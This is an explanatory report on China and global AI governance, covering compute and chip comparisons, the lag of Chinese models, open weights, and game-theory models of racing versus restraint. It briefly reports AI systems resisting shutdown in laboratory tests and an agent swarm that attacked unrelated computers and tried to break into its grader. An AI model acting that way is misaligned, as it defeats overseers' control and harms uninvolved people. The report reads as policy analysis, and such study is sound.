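# China and global AI governance: why an agreement needs China, and what stands in the way

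## What is a global AI governance regime, and why does China matter to it?

A global AI governance regime is the set of agreements, institutions, standards and habits by which states jointly steer artificial intelligence. The term "regime" comes from the study of international relations and doesn't refer here to a particular government. Nuclear weapons, for example, have a regime that includes a treaty against their spread, which would do little without the inspectors from an agency in Vienna who check civilian reactors. It also includes export rules among supplier countries and customs, developed over decades, for how rival governments talk to each other during a crisis.

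AI governance has some of these parts and lacks others. As of December 2026, no legally binding global agreement covers advanced AI. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). If either country stayed out of an agreement, the agreement would not cover a large part of the technology. American participation is at least as doubtful as Chinese participation, but the argument about China is different because some of the people who call China indispensable also want to hold it back.

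### The dangers

Misuse is the most familiar danger. Criminals already use AI systems to help with cyberattacks, and the United Nations panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to make a biological weapon, though it calls the extent of that risk poorly understood. A second danger is loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators did not choose and they cannot stop it. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A third is military escalation, in which AI in weapons or command systems could turn an incident into a war no government wanted. Such an incident could start with an autonomous weapon because, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates one may not know which target it will strike, or when.

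All of these dangers cross borders. An attacker in one country can use a model released in another, so a government that regulates only its own developers protects its citizens from only part of the danger.

### The vocabulary

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Claude Mythos Preview was one in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic described it. That level rises quickly. The best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36 percent in 2023 to about 95 percent in mid-2026. A treaty that defined "frontier" by a fixed score would therefore soon cover models that were no longer at the frontier.

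The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and the United Nations panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse at "almost none". But open weights also appeal to users such as a health ministry in a poorer country, which can keep its patients' data at home and not worry that a foreign supplier will revoke access.

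Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. The panel compares countries by the compute in the 500 largest known clusters of AI machines. AI chips, such as the American company Nvidia's Blackwell, are processors designed for the many parallel calculations that models require. Very few firms can supply the best ones. Nvidia designs them, TSMC in East Asia makes leading-edge chips, and ASML in Europe builds the lithography machines used in chipmaking. The panel reports that a single provider has at least 80 percent of the world market at each of these steps.

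This narrow supply chain gives force to export controls, the mainly American rules that restrict the sale of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. The announcement came three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

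Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can, for example, put many questions to a rival's model and train its own on the answers. American officials have this sort of practice in mind when they accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports both the accusation and China's reply that the United States wants to monopolize the industry.

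Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the long-term aim as a "speed limit" that the two countries would set together. Enforcing a limit requires verification, the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Under an AI treaty, inspectors might count the chips in a data centre, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

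### The layers of governance

International work on AI has several layers, and a government can be active in one and absent from another. Whether China "takes part in AI governance" is therefore a separate question for each layer.

Scientific assessment is the part of a governance regime that requires the least from governments, and it already exists with China's participation. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. Its 40 members, including two from China and two from the United States, serve in a personal capacity. The panel's first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). An older assessment, the International AI Safety Report, began as an interim study, and the UK government dates its first full edition to January 2025. However, the General Assembly confined the UN panel to non-military matters, which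 excludes military escalation. The panel also notes that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share with them, so its science depends on the goodwill of the companies it studies.

There are many voluntary declarations on AI. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The official who oversaw the drafting of the UNESCO recommendation writes in Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন* that 194 states adopted it, including China. The official also objects that countries must endorse the OECD principles to join the organisation's AI partnership, even though many of them had no part in writing those principles. Summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi have produced further texts. Chatham House's *Can the UN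 close the global AI gap?* (2026) cites the UN panel's count of more than 40 types of governance instrument and notes that they are largely voluntary and mostly at company level. Few of them include any measure of whether they work.

Engineers write technical standards, mostly without attention from diplomats. The main venues are a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. A standard sets shared terms and test methods, and it is not binding until a law or contract refers to it. The committees are already at work, but there are no evaluation standards yet that would let one country compare its test of a frontier model with another country's.

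Bilateral understandings are the newest layer. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel, a direct line on which each government can warn the other of a serious AI incident. They have also opened a US–China AI dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would not commit either government to adopt those practices.

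That leaves binding agreements, of which there are almost none. The European Union has binding AI legislation, but it is law within one jurisdiction, not an obligation between states. The closest thing to a general treaty is the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. Thomas Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, describes it as the first legally binding international instrument on the subject. It enters into force once five states have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A month later, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no date of entry into force for the EU, and China was not among the signatories. Even in force,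 the convention would do little about the dangers above, because it aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

Autonomous weapons are discussed separately, and those talks have not produced a treaty either. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties did not decide whether the instrument would be binding, although 163 states had called for negotiations the month before.

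*AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, proposes a complete regime: binding national law wherever frontier laboratories operate, agreed capability thresholds that trigger testing before release, mandatory reporting of incidents across borders, a scientific body, and, for the most capable systems only, inspections of compute modeled on nuclear inspections. The scientific body and some national law already exist. There is a hotline between two countries instead of mandatory incident reporting, and there are no agreed thresholds or inspectors.

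The softer layers might harden into law over time, but the record of cyber diplomacy, which the same article uses as a guide, is mixed. A UN expert group on the security of computer networks first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce eleven voluntary norms, such as a rule against attacking another state's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly endorsed them. The group then deadlocked, the work split into a Russian-sponsored track and an American-backed one, and the permanent body that followed is still non-binding. The article argues that such norms matter anyway because they build habits of consultation, but that there may not be a decade to build those habits for AI.

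### Two claims about China

The Indian Express article argues that no global arrangement can work without China, because China is the only country besides the United States with real frontier capability. It adds that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, where rules for Western developers would not reach them, and that a regime without Beijing would become a Western club and provoke a rival Chinese set of standards. Amodei makes a narrower claim, about slowing down only, in a September 2026 essay that says "global pacing will require cooperation with China". A slowdown fails if a strong competitor ignores it, whereas countries that agree on a common format for incident reports get some use from it no matter who stays out. Although the Indian Express article considers China essential, it calls for the middle powers to start building a regime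 now, with room for the United States and China to join later.

The second claim is that China cannot be brought in, or cannot be trusted if it is. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, has argued both, saying that China had "already rejected" a slowdown and that the comparison with Cold War arms control fails because nobody could check Chinese compliance: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Trump objects for a different reason. After the September summit he told reporters that he would rather not "integrate", since the United States was "leading by a lot" (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). That would be a reason for Washington to stay out even if China were perfectly reliable.

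Anyone who accepts both claims must conclude that no effective global regime is possible. Amodei accepts the first and shares some of the suspicion behind the second. His essay calling for cooperation also called for keeping advanced chips from China, and the Chinese foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering". In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) disputes the second claim on different grounds. She agrees that the two countries will not trust each other, but argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and brakes that the parties can enforce.

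Chinese officials reject the second claim, at least in public. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in September that states should form a consensus-based global framework "at an early date". That month, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a call for mandatory independent testing of frontier models. More than 20 leaders endorsed it, but China did not sign it, and neither did the United States. The distrust is mutual. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies.

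## How much of the world's AI capacity does China hold?

China's share of AI capacity differs widely from one layer of the industry to the next. President Trump's remark that the United States is "leading by a lot" is true of computing power but not of research papers, and for models it depends on the test. Some of the best-known figures are more than a year old.

### Research and researchers

Chinese researchers write more AI papers than researchers in any other country. They produce 23.2 percent of the world's total and receive 20.6 percent of citations, while American researchers receive 12.6 percent of citations (2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual statistical report on the field, cited in The Next Web 2026). Citations are the better measure because they depend on whether other people use the work, though researchers in a large national community also cite one another. Neither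 measure captures much of the work on frontier models, because private firms built 91 percent of the notable models of 2025, by the United Nations panel's count, and firms have little reason to publish methods that competitors could copy.

China's lead in patents is larger but is probably a weaker sign of AI capacity. Chinese entities filed 69.7 percent of AI patents, according to the same index, but fewer than 10 percent of Chinese applications go to foreign patent offices, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. Most have only had to satisfy Chinese examiners, and American patents receive many more citations worldwide.

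Researchers are harder to count. MUFG reproduces a tally by The Economist in which China and the United States lead the world in top AI researchers. The tally is based on papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. It goes by where people work, so someone born and trained in Beijing who works in California adds to the American total.

American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to 1. This comparison leaves out state support, which matters more in China than in the United States. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes local governments that give AI firms office space and some compute, and increasingly want shares in return.

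### Compute

The most quoted figures for compute come from the UN panel, which reports that in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found the same American and Chinese shares. They looked for systems with at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading one, using company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and records of large training runs.

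The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. It contains 8,000 of the roughly 310,000 advanced Nvidia chips that public estimates attribute to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and none of Tencent's 230,000. It includes about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, and a company with smuggled hardware has good reason not to disclose it. Federal Reserve staff (2026) therefore treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound.

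The shares could still be about right even though the totals are far too low, because the American data are also incomplete. The dataset includes 5 percent of Google's H100 chips and none of Apple's. When Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese total with a market-research estimate of all AI computing power in China, they again found that the dataset covered 10 to 20 percent. A harder problem is that the dataset counts compute by location, so if a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia, its compute appears under Malaysia.

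More recently, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, used customs records and data on domestic chip production, rather than announcements, to estimate where the chips went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Customs records are a poor guide to chip smuggling, but they contain traces of it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak speed divided by that of an Nvidia H100, a model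 that began shipping in 2022. The evidence described in Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* includes interviews, sale contracts and photographs of the chips in China, which helps explain the wide range.

The middle estimate is 660,000, which Epoch AI puts at about a third of China's total compute, implying a total near 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives world capacity as 17.1 million, so China would have about 12 percent, which is between the two other estimates.

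A country's total compute is a poor guide to whether it can train a frontier model, because training needs a great deal of compute in one project. China's sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and the visible cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

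But the Americans also divide their compute among many companies. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. On those figures, China's total is about the same as Google's. The essay argues that China could catch up, or even lead, if it were much better than the Americans at concentrating its chips in one project. Nobody has yet reported such a project.

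### Chips and electricity

China is weakest in chipmaking. Epoch AI compares Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia in 2026 as follows:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their combined compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of low-precision operations a second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
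| Transistors per square millimetre, best available process | 113 million | 224 million |
| Chips in the largest fast-linked system | 8,192 (Atlas 950) | 72 |

Huawei thus produces less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimated 4 percent for 2026, using assumptions it called very aggressive in Huawei's favour, and projected 2 percent for 2027. The paper was arguing for keeping export controls, so it helps that Epoch AI's separate model gives a similar figure.

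A single Huawei chip is weaker mainly because it has fewer transistors. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei depends on, can print only half as many transistors on a given area as TSMC can. Huawei could compensate with bigger pieces of silicon, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect, and on a less mature process the losses rise quickly with size. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei shrank the two processing dies in the Ascend 950 from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each.

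Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked right beside the processor, to supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Half of Huawei's planned output for 2026 is a version of the Ascend 950 that uses a slower kind of memory instead. If Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

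These comparisons somewhat overstate Nvidia's advantage when the job is running a model instead of training it, because memory bandwidth then often matters more than arithmetic speed. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, which has a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but performs comparably on some of this work. By Epoch AI's rough prices, the Ascend 950 provides as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

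Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, shown in Shanghai in July and due to ship at the end of 2026, links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in one system, for a total of 8,192 chips. In theory, the system has about 17 times the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia rack with 72 B300s, but it uses 114 times as many chips.

How much of that speed a user gets depends on the work. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can reach every other at full speed. In Huawei's system, data crossing the system passes through shared links that may be congested, so the software has to place the parts of a model that exchange the most data close together. Some models suit this arrangement. A "mixture of experts" model consists of many sub-networks and uses only a few for each piece of text, so a large system can spread them out and give each chip less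 to hold. Huawei has not published the measurements that would settle how well its system performs. Graylin and colleagues consider Huawei's approach an expensive but viable way to train models, and less effective at keeping the cost of each answer low.

Chinese laboratories still train their leading models largely on Nvidia hardware. Graylin and colleagues report that they get access to Blackwell-class chips through partners abroad. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but, according to Epoch AI, went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run. The delivery company Meituan has since said that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, the American licence rule of 16 November,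 which aims to cut off access through partners abroad, will hurt Chinese laboratories less than it would have a year ago.

China has electricity to spare, since it generates more than twice as much as the United States. It needs some of that surplus because its chips are less efficient. Horinger's computing equipment draws about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while the plans for Colossus 2 listed in Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* imply about 1.1 kilowatts. Cheap and plentiful power lets China run inefficient chips, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips. American data centres use more energy than those of any other region, according to Stanford HAI.

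### Models and the gap behind the American frontier

The UN panel counted 59 notable American models in 2025, 35 Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. The AI Index counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, and the Chinese number was 15 a year earlier. Deciding which models are notable takes judgement, but in both counts there are about five American models for every three Chinese ones.

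Four developers get much of the foreign attention. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Graylin and colleagues believe it has no conventional business model and that its value rests on its standing as a national champion. It plans to keep publishing its weights. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models and has kept some of the newer ones closed. Moonshot makes the Kimi series, including K3, which was at the centre of a bitter dispute in the American industry in July 2026. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, publishes the GLM series. The rest of the field is shrinking. Exhibitors at the Shanghai conference showed more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026.

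The AI Futures Project puts China only three to six months behind the United States, even though the United States holds five times the compute. Pilz and colleagues found that the compute behind the most notable models grows four- to fivefold a year, so a fivefold shortage should by itself put China about a year behind. To explain the smaller lag, the AI Futures Project points to the way American companies split their chips. Graylin and colleagues add more efficient algorithms and training abroad, and American officials would add distillation.

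The gap also looks small on the Arena leaderboard, where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the best Chinese model was 2.7 percentage points behind the best American one, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The website *US vs China* reproduces these figures from the AI Index. The March figure is now nine months old, which is longer than the AI Futures Project's estimate of China's entire lag.

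There are good reasons to distrust any single number. Tests distinguish less well between models as scores approach the maximum, and the UN panel notes this problem in a growing number of benchmarks. When the leader answers 95 percent of questions correctly, a model half a year older may be only a few points behind. Models can also memorise answers that were in their training data. Leaderboard voters mostly ask questions that several models can answer well, so their votes are weak evidence of how a model would handle a week of unsupervised programming.

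Public tests also leave out models that laboratories have not released. The UN panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. If American companies are withholding their strongest systems, the gap between the two countries' laboratories is wider than the gap between their products. Chinese firms also withhold models, but they probably have less to withhold because they have less compute.

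The gap looks wider in revenue than on the leaderboard. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But Chinese models are much cheaper, so they may do considerably more than a tenth as much work.

The lag can also vary by task, and the dangerous tasks matter most for a safety agreement. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* relays a July CNBC interview in which Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the US House Homeland Security committee, said he was alarmed by reports of a Chinese open-weight model that matched leading American systems at finding software vulnerabilities. If those reports are correct, China has caught up in one of the skills that worry governments most, and anyone can download the model.

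### Use outside China

American companies are among the most eager users of Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation that found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy. They cited data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, showing that 60 percent of its American traffic in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, 2026).

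The 60 percent figure covers all open-weight models, so the Chinese share is lower. The chairmen warn that router data could greatly understate use, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not appear in OpenRouter's data. The data are also biased toward overstating use, because developers who go through a router are looking for low prices and variety, while a large firm with a contract at OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't need one. Nobody has a reliable national figure, and the chairmen concede that the extent of use is hard to track, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

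They examined three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, though it told CNBC that its AI activity ran overwhelmingly on American models. The food-delivery company DoorDash has authorised several Chinese model families and treats all their output as untrusted. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere has since told the committees it will look into phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

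Price was a large part of the attraction. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the small unit of text that developers charge for. The companies also liked being able to adapt an open model to their own data.

Garbarino and Moolenaar want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and the sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and they propose a national programme to build American open-weight alternatives. Uren likes the proposed programme but finds the security case for the restrictions vague, because any AI system, wherever it was made, could have hidden flaws that ordinary tests might miss. The evidence for economic dependence is stronger, since the two chairmen could not point to an American open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

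Chinese AI has had a mixed reception in poorer countries, despite talk of its dominance. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes Chinese officials and executives pitching free models to ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere at a UN conference in Geneva in July. Some listeners were wary. Chinese firms built Tanzania's fibre network with Chinese loans, but a Tanzanian official said that America "leads the pack" and that start-ups would be able to build on his planned national model with either country's technology. Cameroon is testing a small model for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco have fewer reservations about Chinese models. American policy has helped China's case, because sudden export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June disrupted foreign companies and governments that were using them.

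Chinese laboratories need foreign customers. Graylin and colleagues report that chatbots and other text services earn little inside China and that a growing share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad.

### Possible limits on model exports

Beijing may restrict exports of Chinese AI. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models and semiconductor technology. Officials had earlier met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most capable models, including some unreleased ones.

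The laboratories' leaders gave a different account, telling Graylin and colleagues in Shanghai that they felt no government pressure to close their weights and that Alibaba's more closed approach was a business decision. Xi also encouraged open source in his speech at the same conference. Graylin and colleagues offer three possible explanations for these conflicting signals: officials may not have told the laboratories yet, may disagree among themselves, or may intend something narrower than a general end to open weights.

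A narrow limit, covering only the top one or two models, seems the easiest to reconcile with the laboratories' commercial interests. It would leave most of their growing foreign trade alone, whereas a ban on all open releases would cut them off from that market. Even the narrow limit would mean that the best model China gives away is no longer the best it has, though foreigners now tend to treat the two as the same. Outsiders would then find it harder to estimate the gap, because they could no longer download and test the strongest Chinese systems.

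## What could an agreement achieve without China?

An agreement without China could still cover the leading American laboratories and most of the world's compute. It could make those laboratories test their models, admit outside evaluators and hold back dangerous releases. It could also slow them down, but only for as long as its members were willing to let Chinese models catch up. China is therefore close to indispensable for a lasting slowdown, though not for safety requirements on American laboratories.

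### The case that China is indispensable

The case for including China rests on four premises, the first being that China can build models near the frontier. mtslive's *America First* replies that only one country can produce a frontier model, so the United States might be able to set its own pace without anyone else's agreement. This argument has some merit, because Chinese laboratories owe much of their speed to following American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without that work.

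But a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen is a threat even if a better one exists elsewhere. The advice organisation 80,000 Hours tells readers of *China's AI runs on American chips* to expect whatever worries them about the best American models to come from China about six months later. Even 14 months is a short time in diplomacy, since the UN's cyber experts took eleven years to produce their voluntary norms.

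The harms also cross borders. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of agents built by OpenAI attacked computers that had nothing to do with its task and tried to break into the program grading it. In September, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

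That swarm was American, so the danger does not come only from China. As long as the most capable models are American, rules for American companies address the nearest source of danger. Strong models also help with defence, so a country that stays ahead can find and repair software weaknesses before weaker foreign models exploit them. However, this protects only the people who have the defences. A hospital that runs old software remains vulnerable if it doesn't install the patch, and software patches offer no protection against a pathogen.

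The argument also assumes that other countries will not hold back without some assurance about China, but one American company has already held back a little. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. It had no promise from Beijing in return. But six weeks is much shorter than the lead over China, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at best, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Smaller-scale work also continues during the delay and will make up part of the lost time. Anthropic's example shows that a company will give up some of the lead, which is much easier than giving up all of it.

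Assurance might not be enough for Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people there how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the required lead depends more on fear than on measurement. For instance, people treat scientists' return to China as a sign that China is about to overtake the United States, although 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. If Qian is right, a treaty with perfect inspections could still leave many Americans feeling unsafe.

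The last premise is that nobody can recall an open model's weights once they are released. This is equally true of American models, so on its own it supports rules on release everywhere. The threat from a released model also declines somewhat over time, because defenders get better tools while the original model stays the same. But most Chinese laboratories release the weights of their best models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs closed. If China joined an agreement in 2029, it could not take back models its companies had released in 2027. For open weights, an early agreement with modest terms may therefore be more useful than a strict one reached later.

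### Why promises alone fail

Whether it makes sense for a government to restrain itself depends partly on incentives. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to restrain frontier development or to race. In each cell below, the first number is what the United States gets and the second is what China gets. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | China restrains | China races |
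|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if China shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 4 they could have had by showing restraint. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. A signed promise does not solve it, because signing leaves the payoffs unchanged.

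Checks can change the payoffs. Suppose that each side catches the other's cheating with probability *p*, and that both then go back to racing. A cheater gets 1 if the other side finds out and 5 if it doesn't, so cheating is worth on average

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 5 = 5 − 4*p*.

Keeping the agreement is worth 4, so cheating is worse when 5 − 4*p* < 4, or when *p* is greater than one quarter.

The one-in-four threshold assumes that the cheater gains nothing before discovery. If the cheater keeps a head start worth 3 even after the other side finds out, cheating is worth 5 − 2*p*, and inspectors have to catch more than half of it. The required probability also rises with the size of the prize. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". If the lone racer gets 10 instead of 5, the required probability rises from one quarter to two thirds, so a government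 that talks up the prize also raises the standard of inspection it will need.

The choice changes if the lone racer's payoff drops to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same. A state might see the situation this way if it thought a rushed system could escape control and ruin the winner along with everyone else. Restraint is now better when the other side restrains, by 4 to 3, and racing is still better when the other side races, by 1 to 0. Neither side is tempted to cheat any more, but each still fears being the only one to stop. If a state thinks the other will restrain with probability *q*, restraint is worth 4*q* to it and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so it should restrain only if *q* is more than one half. The problem is now one of mutual assurance, and inspections serve to reassure each side that the other is restraining.

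*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, better than the prisoner's dilemma does. A state would race only if it expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, but that is also when the risks of war and loss of control are highest. This argument is persuasive for a government that believes superintelligence would be both powerful and dangerous. But Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, and someone who believes only in its power will still see a payoff of 5.

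Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much a state would have to fear losing control of superintelligence before it would choose to pause. In their model, two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing for maximum safety. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, it faces a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. They chose that figure after looking at several surveys of experts. They measure the harm of losing control relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

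For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give the following results:

- Both states race if the cost of losing control is below about 1.6.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the trust dilemma, where each will pause if the other does.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage is only 70 percent as large, because the loser still shares in some of the benefits, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The model is also very simple, with two states that each choose once and face no elections. Its thresholds therefore don't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they show that a pause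 can be in a state's own interest, depending on what its leaders fear.

### How long a lead lasts

A country that is ahead can slow down for a while without any agreement. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *r* of its former pace, while the follower continues at the leader's old pace. The lead then shrinks by 1 − *r* months every month and lasts *L*/(1 − *r*) months.

Estimates of China's lag range from about 3 to 12 months, and 8 is a convenient middle value. With *L* = 8, the leader loses its lead after 8 months of a full pause, or after 16 months at half pace. The right-hand column of the table below shows the results if the follower also slows, to three quarters of the leader's old speed.

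| Leader's pace | Follower does not slow | Follower slows to three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 8 months | 11 months |
| Half pace | 16 months | 32 months |
| Three-quarter pace | 32 months | the lead never runs out |

If the leading laboratories slowed down, Chinese laboratories might well slow down too, because some of their speed comes from following the leaders. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist "drafting", or riding close behind another to meet less wind. Distillation is one way they do this. Followers can also read about techniques that others have already shown to work, and buy older training data at a fraction of its original price.

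According to ChinaTalk, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, a wider ratio than the one between the two countries' totals. Past experience suggests that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months. The evidence for this estimate is thin and comes partly from DeepSeek's published experiments with its R1 model.

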